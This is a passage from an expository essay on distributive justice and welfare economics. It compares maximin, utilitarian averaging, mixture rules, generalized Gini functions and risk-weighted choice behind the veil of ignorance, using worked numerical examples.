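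Rawls answered his critics in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), a year before Harsanyi's article came out. He calls the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and sets out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule. One of his arguments, already used in *A Theory of Justice*, is that people must be able to keep the agreement they make behind the veil. It is hard to ask those who do worst under an arrangement to keep supporting it merely because others gain more than they lose. This argument involves no gamble and no adversary, so if the case for the minimum really rests on it, the derivation from a large W is irrelevant.

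The distinction answers the aeroplane case, but not another of Harsanyi's cases. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. If the doctor attends only to the worse-off patient, he lets the healthy one die. Rawls denies that his criterion applies to such small-scale decisions, since he means it for the main institutions of society. An economist who uses the minimum as a social welfare function will find this reply harder to make, because the function ranks any two utility vectors, whatever situation they come from.

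In a late essay, Harsanyi predicted that a criterion as extreme as maximizing the minimum could only have extreme consequences, perhaps even a civil war over redistribution. Fleurbaey and colleagues, who edited the essay, point out that economists have often used this criterion to calculate optimal taxes without getting extreme results. Very high taxes discourage people from earning, which leaves less to redistribute, so even a planner who cares only about the poorest has a reason to stop well short of equality. But the editors accept that other policies might produce the extremes he feared.

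Under the minimum, no gain to others can make up for a loss to the worst-off person, and any gain to her, however small, makes up for losses to people who remain better off than she is. Suppose we take 14 units from the third person in A and only 0.01 of a unit reaches the first, which gives (1.01, 4, 2). Average utility falls from 7 to 2.34, but the planner approves because the minimum has risen. Gajdos and Kandil describe this attitude as an extreme aversion to uncertainty. The chooser must think that being the worst-off person for certain is at least as good as not knowing who she will be. In A, she would give up her chance of 4 or 16 and get nothing in return. They think it very unlikely that rational choice requires this.

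### A floor under everyone's weight

Now suppose that the planner knows a little about the weights. She is sure that nobody should count for less than some fraction γ of her fair share. If the fair shares are equal, W contains every weight vector in which each person's weight is at least γ/n. The worst-case value is then the mixture rule,

V(s) = γ × average + (1 − γ) × minimum.

To prove this, take any weight vector w in W and set aside γ/n for each person. The remaining weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 − γ. If γ is less than 1, we can divide them by 1 − γ to get another weight vector v, so that

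w·s = γ × average + (1 − γ) × (v·s).

The adversary can choose any v, because adding the floors back always gives a member of W, but he can't change the first term. He does best by putting all of v on the worst-off person, which makes v·s equal to the minimum. If γ is 1, the floors use up all the weight and only the average is left.

With three people and γ = ½, each person's weight is at least 1/6, which gives the weight set from the running example. The adversary's weights for A are again (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and A's value of 4 is half of 7 plus half of 1. The planner is indifferent between A and B when γ is 3/8 and prefers B when γ is smaller.

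The fair shares don't have to be equal. Cousins notes that any feasible list of minimum weights can be written in this form. If the planner insists on at least 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for three groups, which add up to 0.5, then γ is 0.5 and the fair shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The formula then uses a weighted average. Cousins finds it rather surprising that a simple lower bound on the weights produces this rule, which others had derived from axioms. Deschamps and Gevers gave one set of axioms in 1978, and Bossert and Kamaga, and Schneider and Kim, gave others in 2020. Each set strengthens the axioms for the Gini function in some way. Cousins considers them rather heavy-handed, but he offers his own derivation to complement arguments from fairness, not to replace them.

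### What the floor protects

The floor guarantees that everybody counts, but not that anybody reaches a particular level of utility. A society in which someone has almost nothing can still score well under the mixture rule if the average is high enough.

Since everybody counts, the planner no longer ignores gains to people above the bottom. With γ = ½, (1, 5, 16) is better than (1, 4, 16) by 1/6. The worst-off person loses her veto but keeps a large advantage. In a society of three with γ = ½, a unit of utility counts four times as much if it goes to her as it does if it goes to anyone else. In general, the ratio is

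1 + n(1 − γ)/γ,

as long as she remains the only worst-off person.

This ratio grows with the population, so when each entry in the vector is one person, the same γ represents very different moral views in a village and in a country. With γ = ½ and a million people, the ratio is just over a million, because half of all the weight goes to the worst-off person alone. A planner who thought of γ = ½ as a moderate compromise might be surprised that it rules out taking one unit from the worst-off person even to give one unit to each of 900,000 others. She could set γ much closer to 1, or let each entry stand for one of a handful of large groups instead of a single person.

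The worst-off person also loses all her extra weight as soon as somebody else is worse off. With γ = ½ again, (3, 3, 9) is better than (2, 5, 9), by 4 to 3.67, because the first person is at the bottom and gains a unit. If the third person has 1 instead of 9 in both options, (2, 5, 1) is better than (3, 3, 1), by 1.83 to 1.67, because a unit gained by the first person now counts no more than a unit lost by the second, who loses two. The ranking reverses although nothing has changed for the first two people, so the mixture rule is not separable. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a person's claim comes from how badly off she is or from being worse off than everyone else.

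### The ignorant observer

Gajdos and Kandil derive the mixture from choice behind the veil of ignorance. They keep Harsanyi's observer and his principle of acceptance but drop the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. Instead, she is given a set of probability distributions over identities and knows only that one of them will determine who she is. She faces an ordinary lottery if the set contains a single distribution, and is completely ignorant if it contains all of them.

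Gilboa and Schmeidler's chooser also has a set of probabilities, but it is part of her psychology and we can discover it only from her choices. In Gajdos and Kandil's model, the set describes what the observer has been told, and she has preferences over pairs of an allocation and a set. For example, she might prefer being the second person in A for certain to having A with no idea who she will be. Gajdos and Kandil want to separate two questions that they think Harsanyi and Rawls may have confused. The first is how a rational person chooses with a given amount of information. The second, which is the only moral question of the two, is how much information an impartial person may have.

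Several of their axioms, such as the one that favours mixtures, resemble those behind the general theorem about weight sets. One axiom says that if the observer prefers one allocation to another under every distribution in a set, she also prefers it when she knows only that the true distribution is in the set. Another says that she ranks information consistently when someone mixes two sets by a lottery. Together with some more technical conditions, these axioms imply that she judges each allocation by its worst case over some, and perhaps all, of the distributions that her information allows.

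Two more axioms determine which ones. One is anonymity. The other, *restricted mixture neutrality*, applies when two allocations are equally good and the same distribution is the worst one for both. A mixture of them is then exactly as good as either, because mixing offers no protection against that worst case. It follows that the observer takes the full set of distributions and shrinks it towards its centre by some proportion. To get a ranking of societies, Gajdos and Kandil assume that social preferences are those of an observer who is completely ignorant of her identity. The result is

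θ × minimum + (1 − θ) × average,

where θ is between 0 and 1. Their θ is the weight on the minimum, so it equals 1 − γ in the notation of the mixture rule. Harsanyi's average has θ = 0 and Rawls's minimum has θ = 1.

The distributions the ignorant observer considers are exactly those in Cousins's weight set, but the floor has a different meaning. Cousins's planner knows that everyone must be given some weight, and the adversary has to respect that. The ignorant observer has no such knowledge, and she leaves out the most lopsided distributions only because she is not fully pessimistic. A more or less pessimistic observer would have a different θ.

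Gajdos and Kandil conclude that one cannot choose between Rawls and Harsanyi on grounds of impartiality. Rawls's observer and Harsanyi's are both completely ignorant of who they are, and differ only in how much they dislike uncertainty. This conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts that ignorance means a set of distributions. Rejecting the less obvious axioms, anonymity and restricted mixture neutrality, would not help either side, because even more rules would then be compatible with the veil.

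They then argue for a θ strictly between 0 and 1. A θ above 0 answers Diamond because (1, 0) is then worth (1 − θ)/2, less than the equal split's ½. Keeping θ below 1 avoids the extreme aversion to uncertainty. This compromise rules out both Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Rawls's maximin, but they doubt that Rawls would have minded very much. His main purpose was to find an alternative to utilitarianism, and in 1974 he wrote of maximin that "I do not wish to overemphasize this criterion".

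The theorem's weakness is how it measures utility. If we double all of one person's von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, her preferences stay the same, so equal weights mean nothing until something fixes each person's scale. Gajdos and Kandil fix it by giving each person 0 in her worst alternative and 1 in her best. This rests on an axiom that everybody can reach the same range of well-being. They consider the objection that a disabled person may not be able to live as well as someone otherwise just like her, and reply that the alternatives should include one in which she is not disabled. That may work for a very broad list of possible societies, but it works less well for the short list a real planner faces, where one person may stand to lose her home and another a shorter commute, and both losses would count as a fall from 1 to 0. Gajdos and Kandil also admit that the difficulty raised by Sen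 and Weymark remains, since these numbers need not match people's actual well-being.

They also give a counterexample to their own axiom. Consider three people with utilities of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (½, ½, 0). The minimum is 0 and the average is 1/3 in each case, so the mixture rule ranks all three as equal whatever θ is. But the last one treats the first two people equally without making the third person worse off. This is Diamond's objection again, applied to people other than the worst-off. Similarly, moving two units in A from the third person to the second gives (1, 6, 14), which is worth 4 with γ = ½, exactly as A is. A planner who uses the mixture gives extra weight to whoever is worst off and is an ordinary utilitarian about everyone else, however unequal they are.

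## The Gini function: known weights, unknown owners

The mixture rule ignores inequality among people above the bottom because it has only two weights, one for the worst-off person and one for everybody else. A Gini function can have a different weight for every rank. The planner lists the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by the weight for its rank and adds up the results. The weights are nonnegative, add up to one and never increase on the way up the list. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the whole family. Its standard member for three people has the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the values of the two example societies are

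A: (5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 16)/9 = 33/9 ≈ 3.67

B: (5 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 9)/9 = 34/9 ≈ 3.78.

The planner picks B by a small margin. Moving from A to B takes seven units from the best-off person and gives one to each of the other two, so a Gini function ranks B above A exactly when its weight on the best-off person is below 1/8.

Moving two units in A from the third person to the second gives (1, 6, 14), which the standard Gini function values at 4.11. A planner with the mixture rule was indifferent to this transfer. It raises the standard Gini value because the person who receives the units has a larger weight than the person who gives them up. Any Gini function whose weights fall at every step satisfies the strict Pigou–Dalton principle. The standard function also handles the case that Gajdos and Kandil raised against their own axiom, since it values (½, ½, 0) at 2/9 and (1, 0, 0) at only 1/9.

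### Where 5, 3 and 1 come from

The Gini coefficient is the most common measure of income inequality. To compute it, we pair everyone with everyone, including themselves, average the differences within the pairs and divide by twice the mean. The nine pairs in A have differences that add up to 60, so the average difference is 6.67 and the coefficient is 6.67/14, or 0.476. The value of A under the standard Gini function is its mean times one minus this coefficient:

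7 × (1 − 0.476) ≈ 3.67.

This holds for every utility vector with a positive mean. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the difference between them. The average of the lower numbers over all nine pairs is therefore the mean minus half the average difference, which is the mean times one minus the coefficient. We can also find this average by counting. The worst-off person has the lower number in five of the nine pairs, the middle person in three, and the best-off person in one, where she is paired with herself. With n people, the same count gives the person at rank i from the bottom a weight of (2(n − i) + 1)/n².

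*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, calls this average of lower numbers the Sen mean, after Amartya Sen. If everyone had the Sen mean, the result would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The Gini coefficient is the share of the mean lost to inequality, which is nearly half in A.

The coefficient alone would be a bad guide to policy, because it is zero when everyone is equally miserable. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) makes this point about recommender systems, where a designer may want to even out how often users see different items. Minimising the coefficient can leave everybody worse off than necessary, but it does no harm in the paper's problem, where the total exposure is fixed. For three items, the paper's weights would be in the proportion 3 : 2 : 1, which is the result of adding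 1, 1, 1 to 5, 3, 1. With a fixed total, the added weights contribute the same amount to every option, so 3 : 2 : 1 and 5 : 3 : 1 rank the options identically.

### Six ways to hand out three weights

So far the planner has had to assign the weights to ranks herself. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins lets the adversary assign them. The planner knows the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 but not which person has which, so W contains the six possible assignments. For A, these give weighted averages of 3.67, 4.33, 6.33, 7.67, 9.67 and 10.33. The adversary picks the lowest, 3.67, which puts 5/9 on the worst-off person and 1/9 on the best-off.

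He does the same in every society. Take two people with utilities x ≤ y, and two weights a ≥ b. Then

(ax + by) − (bx + ay) = (a − b)(x − y) ≤ 0,

so giving the larger weight to the worse-off person never leads to a higher total. With more people, suppose that an assignment gives some better-off person a larger weight than some worse-off person. Swapping those two weights can't raise the total, by the argument for two people, and nobody else's weight changes. We can keep making such swaps until the weights fall as the utilities rise. No assignment can have a lower total than the one we end with, and that one is the Gini function. Mathematicians call this the rearrangement inequality.

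The convex hull of the six assignments contains exactly those weight vectors in which nobody has more than 5/9 of the weight and no two people together have more than 8/9. A planner who was sure only of these two limits would rank societies the same way.

The mixture rule with equal fair shares is also a Gini function. Every rank gets weight γ/n, and the lowest rank gets a further 1 − γ. With three people and γ = ½, the weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The largest and smallest weights both exceed those of the standard Gini function, 5/9 and 1/9, so neither weight set contains the other, and neither rule is at least as egalitarian as the other. The mixture gives A a higher value than the standard Gini function does (4 against 3.67), but it gives (0, 6, 6) a lower one (2 against 2.67).

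We can see what the mixture leaves out by writing a Gini function in terms of what the lowest one, two or more people have, as Do and Usunier do. The standard function for three people is

2/9 × minimum + 4/9 × average of the two lowest + 3/9 × average of all three.

The mixture has only the first and last terms. With a million people, there are 999,998 terms between them, and a Gini function may put weight on any of these.

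The family of Gini functions is very large. Let us say that a policy is wasteful if some other feasible policy gives at least as much in total to the worst-off member, the worst-off two, and so on, and more in at least one of these totals. Do and Usunier study recommender systems that can choose rankings at random, and apply one Gini function to users and another to items. They prove that every policy that isn't wasteful for users and items jointly is best for some choice of weights. So a planner who says she will use a Gini function reveals little about which policy she will choose unless she also states her weights.

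### The sizes of groups

The planner has to know the list of weights before the adversary's game begins. Cousins suggests that each entry in the utility vector might represent a group, and each weight a group's share of the population. The planner would then know all the shares but not which group each one belongs to.

Suppose that three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a population, and that their members have the utilities in A. The adversary gives a weight of 0.5 to the worst-off group, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.2 to the best-off, so A is worth 4.9. The average utility in the population is guaranteed to be at least 4.9, whichever group has which share. But the worst-off group counts as half the population even if it is the smallest. If it is the smallest and the best-off group is the largest, the true average is 9.4.

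This is an odd account of fairness because it gives a badly-off minority a lot of priority and a badly-off majority none, a pattern egalitarians would be unlikely to choose on purpose. If the worst-off group really is the smallest and the best-off group the largest, each member of the worst-off group counts 6.25 times as much as each member of the best-off. If the worst-off group really is the largest and the best-off the smallest, the adversary's weights match the true ones, so every person counts the same.

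The amount of priority also depends on how unequal the group sizes are. The standard weights require groups of about 56, 33 and 11 per cent. If the groups are equally large, all the weights are equal and the planner is a utilitarian. The same is true when each entry represents one person, since everyone is then a group of one. Economists usually apply Gini functions to individuals, and in that case Cousins's reading gives no reason for unequal weights.

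The value also depends on how the groups are listed. Suppose the best-off group has the 50 per cent share, and an official lists it as two groups of 25 per cent with the same utility. The planner now knows that the shares are 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent. The worst-off group can have at most 0.3 of the weight, and the value of the same society rises from 4.9 to 8.5.

If the planner looks up which group is which, W shrinks to one weight vector and her rule becomes the population average. Someone who wanted to favour the worst-off because they are worst off would still do so after looking this up. The list might instead describe something harder to look up, such as people's capacities to benefit, but then the planner is uncertain about the utilities themselves.

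### The worse off of two people

The count of pairs that produced 5, 3 and 1 suggests another interpretation, which needs no adversary. If we draw two people at random from the society, with replacement, the standard Gini value is the expected value of the lower of their two utilities. In A, the chance that at least one draw picks the worst-off person is 5/9.

Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, introduced a family of Gini functions that we can get by drawing k people instead of two. All k draws land at rank i or higher with probability ((n − i + 1)/n)ᵏ. If we subtract the chance that they all land above rank i, we get the chance that the worst-off person drawn has exactly that rank:

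[(n − i + 1)ᵏ − (n − i)ᵏ]/nᵏ.

This is the weight for rank i. It produces the following values for A and B.

| Draws | Weights, from the lowest rank up | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 3.67 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 19/27, 7/27, 1/27 | 2.33 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.00002 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

One draw gives the average, and the value approaches the minimum as the number of draws, k, grows. The formula also makes sense when k is not a whole number. A and B tie when k is about 1.89, so two draws are barely enough to favour B. *Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) extends the coefficient differently, by taking the expected gap between the best-off and the worst-off of several people drawn. This measure responds to both ends of the distribution, while the Donaldson–Weymark functions with large k hardly respond to the top.

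Duplicating everyone in a society doesn't change its value for any given k. For (1, 1, 4, 4, 16, 16), for instance, the standard weights are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, all divided by 36, and each pair has the same total weight as the corresponding person in A. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, report that among functions whose relative weights, counted from the top down, don't depend on the number of people, only the Donaldson–Weymark functions are unchanged by this duplication. The standard relative weights don't depend on the number of people because, from the top down, they are always proportional to 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

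In a large population, the standard function spreads weight over many people, whereas the mixture puts a large weight on a single person. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (Greselin, Pellegrino and Vernizzi, 2020) gives the weights in the limit. Someone better off than a fraction p of the population counts for 2(1 − p) times the average weight. The very poorest count about twice as much as the person in the middle, and the poorest tenth have 19 per cent of the total weight.

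Someone behind the veil of ignorance will live only one life, so she has no obvious reason to imagine drawing two and receiving the worse. Lara Buchak's theory provides a reason, because it allows a person to give extra weight to worse outcomes even when she knows that her chances are equal. Araar and Duclos suggest an explanation without a veil. Each person meets one other member of society at random, and if he is worse off, her concern for him lowers her own well-being to his level. The standard Gini value is the average well-being of these altruists, and a larger k means that each of them meets more people.

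They also show that the same number can come from resentment instead of sympathy. Suppose each person compares herself with everyone, including herself, and feels deprived by however much more each of them has. In A, the first person has 3 less than the second and 15 less than the third, so her average deprivation over all three comparisons is 6. The second person's average is 4 and the third's is 0. The average across all three people is 3.33, and subtracting it from average utility gives 3.67 again. Araar and Duclos take the idea of relative deprivation from the sociologist W. G. Runciman, and apply it to any number of draws by weighting deprivation differently at different ranks.

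Neither of these stories fits easily with a welfare function that starts from utilities. If a person's utility already includes her resentment or sympathy, the Gini function counts these feelings twice. If it doesn't, her utility isn't a full measure of how well off she is. A defender can say that being worse off than others is bad for a person, or unfair to her, whether or not she minds. This is a claim about justice, and it would support the rule without relying on the random draws.

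### Axioms without an adversary

Cousins remarks that the axioms for the Gini family have nothing to do with robustness. Weymark's ranking is continuous and anonymous, favours higher utilities, and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. Many rules meet these conditions, and Weymark narrows them down with another, which he calls weak independence of income source. Araar and Duclos explain that if two distributions agree in the income from every source but one, the inequality of the remaining source determines which distribution is more unequal.

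For a welfare ranking, the condition applies to two societies that rank people in the same order. Suppose we give each person an extra amount that is the same in both societies, and nobody gets less than a person below her. The condition requires that the ranking of the two societies stay the same. For example, adding (0, 10, 20) to A and B gives (1, 14, 36) and (2, 15, 29), and the standard Gini function still ranks B above A by 1/9.

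The restriction to the same order is important. If we add (20, 10, 0) instead, A becomes (21, 14, 16) and B becomes (22, 15, 9), and the ranking reverses, with A scoring 15.44 and B 12.44. The extra units go mainly to those who had least, which leaves the three people in A fairly close together but makes the best-off person in B the worst-off.

Under the income-source axiom, adding the same amounts to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, as long as the order of people stays the same. The planner must therefore trade one rank's utility against another's at a constant rate. If a unit for the lowest rank is worth 5/3 of a unit for the middle rank in A, it is worth the same in every other society. Constant rates make the welfare function a weighted sum. Anonymity then requires the same weights for every order of people, and the Pigou–Dalton principle makes the weights fall from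 the lowest rank to the highest. Without that principle, the weights could favour the rich, so the concern for equality comes from Pigou–Dalton, and the income-source axiom only gives it a particular form.

Many impartial worst-case rules violate Weymark's axiom. Suppose a planner can't decide between two lists of weights, 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, 1/2, 0, and values each society by the lower of the two results. Both (0, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 2) are then worth 2, so she is indifferent between them. If we give the third person six more units in both, she prefers (0, 6, 12), which is worth 3, to (2, 2, 8), which is worth 2. This planner is impartial and cautious, and her rule satisfies all six axioms behind the general theorem about weight sets. She fails the seventh only because W comes from two lists. In the adversary's game, assuming that the planner knows a single list has the same role as Weymark's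 axiom, and it needs at least as much defence.

Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, describes another route to the same family, due to Udo Ebert, which keeps scale invariance and translation invariance but weakens separability. Deschamps and Gevers proved that full separability, combined with these invariances and some mild conditions, leaves only the utilitarian sum and leximin. Ebert requires only that the planner ignore any *rank* at which the two societies being compared have the same utility.

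The comparison that caused trouble for the mixture rule shows the difference. The standard Gini function ranks (2, 5, 9) above (3, 3, 9), by 3.78 to 3.67. Changing the third person's 9 to 6 in both leaves the order unchanged, because she is still the best off. If she has 1 instead, she becomes the worst off, and (3, 3, 1) beats (2, 5, 1) by 1.89 to 1.78. In the move from (2, 5) to (3, 3), the first person's gain of one now has a weight of 3/9 instead of 5/9, and the second person's loss of two has a weight of 1/9 instead of 3/9. So the welfare of a person whom the choice does not affect can still determine which option ranks higher. Sakamoto regards giving up full separability as the reasonable way to avoid choosing between the sum and leximin.

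### Priority by rank

Under a Gini function, a person's claim to an extra unit depends on how many people are better or worse off than she is, not on how well off she is. The middle person in A has a utility of 4 and a weight of 3/9. If the best-off person falls from 16 to 3, the middle person becomes the best-off and her weight drops to 1/9, although her utility is still 4. This drop is right for someone who thinks that unfairness lies in being worse off than others, but it is a mistake on Parfit's priority view.

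The size of the gap between two people doesn't matter either. Moving half a unit from the second person to the first raises the value of (1, 4, 16) by 1/9, and that of (3, 4, 16) by the same amount. Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, finds that the effect of a small transfer on the coefficient usually depends mostly on how many ranks separate the two people. Suppose five people have utilities of 0, 4, 10, 11 and 12. Moving half a unit from the second person to the first raises the standard Gini value by 0.04. Moving half a unit from the fifth to the third raises it by 0.08, only because another person ranks between them, although the gap between those two is half as large and both are far better off. Using three draws instead of two reverses the order in this example, but the effect still depends on ranks, and enough extra people between 10 and 12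 would reverse it again.

Elchanan Ben-Porath and Itzhak Gilboa called this the most salient drawback of such measures, as Araar and Duclos report, and the power means avoid it by responding to levels. One advantage of ranks is that the planner needs no theory about where utility begins to matter, but they also commit her to some surprising refusals. Suppose a million people are equally well off, and a policy would take one unit from one of them and benefit another. The loser falls to the lowest rank and the winner rises to the highest, and the standard weights for these ranks are in the proportion 1,999,999 to 1. The planner therefore refuses unless the winner gains almost two million units, even if everyone lives in luxury. Sakamoto objects that rules of this kind can respond to relative inequality but reflect no compassion for the level of well-being itself.

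## Risk aversion as a route to the Gini function, and the problem of risky policies

Cousins's reading of the Gini function gives no reason for unequal weights when each entry in the utility vector is one person. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, finds a reason in the chooser's attitude to risk. She keeps Harsanyi's chooser but denies that this chooser must go by expected utility. Her argument has five premises:

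1. People behind the veil all assign the same utility to any given life.
2. They think they have an equal chance of being each person.
3. They rank options by risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets someone give extra weight to worse outcomes.
4. We should ascribe to them the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.
5. Their preferences determine how society ought to distribute things.

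Society should therefore rank distributions by a Gini function whose weights match that cautious attitude. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism, because it gives priority to people who are worse off than others, however well off they are in absolute terms.

She takes the shared utilities and equal chances from Harsanyi without arguing for them. In her view, the equal chances express the idea that everyone counts the same, so they are a moral premise and don't depend on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.

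### Weighting the worse outcomes

To work out a risk-weighted expected utility, the chooser starts with the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and then adds each possible improvement on it. Instead of multiplying an improvement by her chance of getting it, she multiplies it by some function r of that chance. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and pᵢ is the chance of getting at least uᵢ, the value is

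u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The risk function r must have r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability p rises. If r(p) = p, the value is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex risk function, such as r(p) = p², which discounts an improvement more heavily the less likely it is.

Suppose a society has two people, with utilities x ≤ y, and r(p) = p². The chooser is sure of x and has a chance of ½ of getting a further y − x. Since r(½) = ¼, the society is worth

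x + ¼(y − x) = ¾x + ¼y.

The worse-off person has a weight of ¾ and the better-off person a weight of ¼. In A = (1, 4, 16), the chance of getting at least 4 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 16 is 1/3. The same chooser therefore values A at 1 + 4/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 12 ≈ 3.67, and she values B = (2, 5, 9) at about 3.78. The standard Gini function gives the same values.

With n people, the weight for rank i from the bottom is r((n − i + 1)/n) − r((n − i)/n). If r(p) = pᵏ, these are the Donaldson–Weymark weights for k draws, so someone who finds it odd to imagine drawing several lives and getting the worst can instead read k as a degree of caution. Setting r(p) = γp for p < 1 and r(1) = 1 gives the mixture rule. Buchak thinks a risk function should perhaps be continuous, which would exclude the mixture and the minimum.

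Whether this is rational is a question about individual choice, which Buchak illustrates with a career decision. Someone has a dull, stable job worth 4 to her and could join a start-up instead. The start-up gives her a 20 per cent chance of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so by Harsanyi's standard she should quit. With r(p) = p² it is worth only 3.10, so she stays. Buchak argues that the worker's utilities and probabilities don't settle how much the better possibilities should count in her decision. Weighting them by their probability is one answer, but Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it to others. A reader who accepts the axioms of expected utility will reject this argument, and for him choice behind the veil still favours the highest average utility.

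### Choosing for a stranger

If many attitudes to risk are rational, people behind the veil might disagree, and the argument would yield no single rule. The fourth premise is meant to prevent this. Buchak supports it with an example about an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder. He is in moderate pain and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself. But if you don't know how he feels about risk, you should apply ice, even if you would have chosen heat in his place.

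If you are buying ice cream for a stranger, the fact that most people like chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate, but the fact that most people would risk the heat is not a good enough reason to risk it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that when we choose for strangers, we should be as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person, unless we know that they would take the risk themselves.

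The words "any reasonable person" exclude the minimum. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident has coherent preferences, but Buchak thinks such a person gives too much weight to the worst case. Harsanyi said much the same about his traveller who won't fly to Chicago.

Buchak admits that she can't say exactly where reasonable caution ends, so the argument supports a family of rules rather than particular weights. She also assumes, tentatively, that there is a single most cautious attitude and that its risk function is convex. Convexity isn't guaranteed, because taking the lower of two convex functions at every point can produce a function that isn't convex. Where it isn't, some better-off rank would have more weight than a worse-off one.

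The fifth premise connects what people would choose behind the veil with what society should do, and Buchak offers two defences of it. The first is that fairness requires people to assume a cautious attitude, just as it requires ignorance of one's identity. The second is that we owe a justification to everyone who could have done better under a different arrangement, and a stronger one to those who are worse off. Better-off people might accept a loss of 20 units so that worse-off people can gain 10, but perhaps not a loss of 2,000. This defence counts against ranking societies by either their average or their minimum, and it does not depend on a gamble. Someone who finds it convincing may wonder what the veil adds, though Buchak, following Rawls, thinks that the parts of such an argument support one another.

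In experiments that Erik Nord published in 1993, people comparing distributions of health counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most were much less cautious about their own health. A theory that simply applies people's own attitudes to risk to social choice has trouble explaining this difference. Buchak's account leads us to expect it, because most people are less cautious than the most cautious reasonable person. She concedes that the evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments measured attitudes to risk on the assumption that people maximise expected utility.

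### Known chances and unknown ones

Buchak's chooser and a planner who faces the adversary of the permutation set give every fixed society the same value, so we could not tell them apart by how they rank societies. In A, both multiply the utilities by 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from the lowest utility to the highest. The chooser does this because she cares more about what happens to her if she is unlucky, while the planner does it because she doesn't know which weight belongs to which person, and this assignment would be the worst for her.

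More information would let us tell the planner and Buchak's chooser apart. The planner would switch to the true weights if she found out who had which. Buchak's chooser already knows that her chance of each place is one third, so she has nothing more to learn about it. The economist John Quiggin considered a chooser of this kind in 1993, but he interpreted the weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs about the chances and saw no reason why they should guide social choice. Buchak agrees that such beliefs would have no place behind the veil, because they are mistaken. Her argument works only if the weights express how much a person cares about bad outcomes. With that interpretation, she also avoids Harsanyi's objection to the maximin rule, that people who use it act as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

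Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers the case where the chances are unknown. Suppose you win $10 if a coin lands heads. One coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and you think these equally likely. As with Ellsberg's urns, many people would rather bet on the fair coin. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average. Stefánsson argues that people who prefer the fair coin have the same attitude towards chances, since they prefer a sure chance of one half to a gamble between a chance of zero and a chance of one. If he is right, Buchak's fourth premise has a consequence she did not intend, which is that we should dislike unknown chances when we choose for strangers, because many reasonable people dislike them.

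Risk-weighted expected utility can't represent this dislike. Stefánsson uses a theory he developed with Richard Bradley, in which the value of an outcome may depend on what the chances were. In one of his examples, half of a society is well off and half is not. Lives in the two groups are worth 9 and 4 by themselves, but as parts of this unequal society they might be worth only 3 and 2, which makes the society worth 2.5 on average. Nobody's own welfare is lower, but each life contributes less to the society's value because of how others are faring. Stefánsson calls the resulting rule distribution-sensitive utilitarianism and regards it as a form of egalitarianism. Buchak denies that inequality is bad in itself, so she could not accept this reading of her view.

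The rule becomes ordinary utilitarianism only if the chances stop mattering once we know the outcome. When a patient dies of kidney failure, for example, it must not matter whether he had the same chance as everyone else of getting the hospital's only kidney. Stefánsson proves that a chooser who thinks this way cannot dislike unknown chances. A similar proof excludes Parfit's priority view.

Stefánsson's conclusion is much less definite than Buchak's. Distribution-sensitive utilitarianism doesn't say whether A is better than B, because it leaves open whether a life's contribution depends on ranks, on the size of the gaps between people or on both. Gajdos and Kandil's ignorant observer also dislikes unknown chances, but their axioms give her a specific rule, the mixture rule. Stefánsson acknowledges that a convinced utilitarian could reject his conclusion and infer instead either that rational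 people don't mind unknown chances or that choices behind the veil don't determine what is just. He says one could also conclude that an argument so sensitive to how we model the chooser can't settle the dispute between the main theories.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, doubts that the chooser could know her chances if she is choosing principles for a society's main institutions, as Rawls's parties are. She would have to know how many people each principle would put in each social class, which depends on wages, tastes and technology. In an article that Weithman quotes, Buchak argues that if we could discover the class sizes, we should let the chooser know them, because they couldn't tempt her to favour herself. Weithman replies that choosing fundamental principles of justice takes more than impartiality. His objection does not affect a planner comparing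 A with B, since those vectors already list everyone's utility. But it does point to an uncertainty that the argument has so far left out, since a planner may not know which utility vector her policy will produce.

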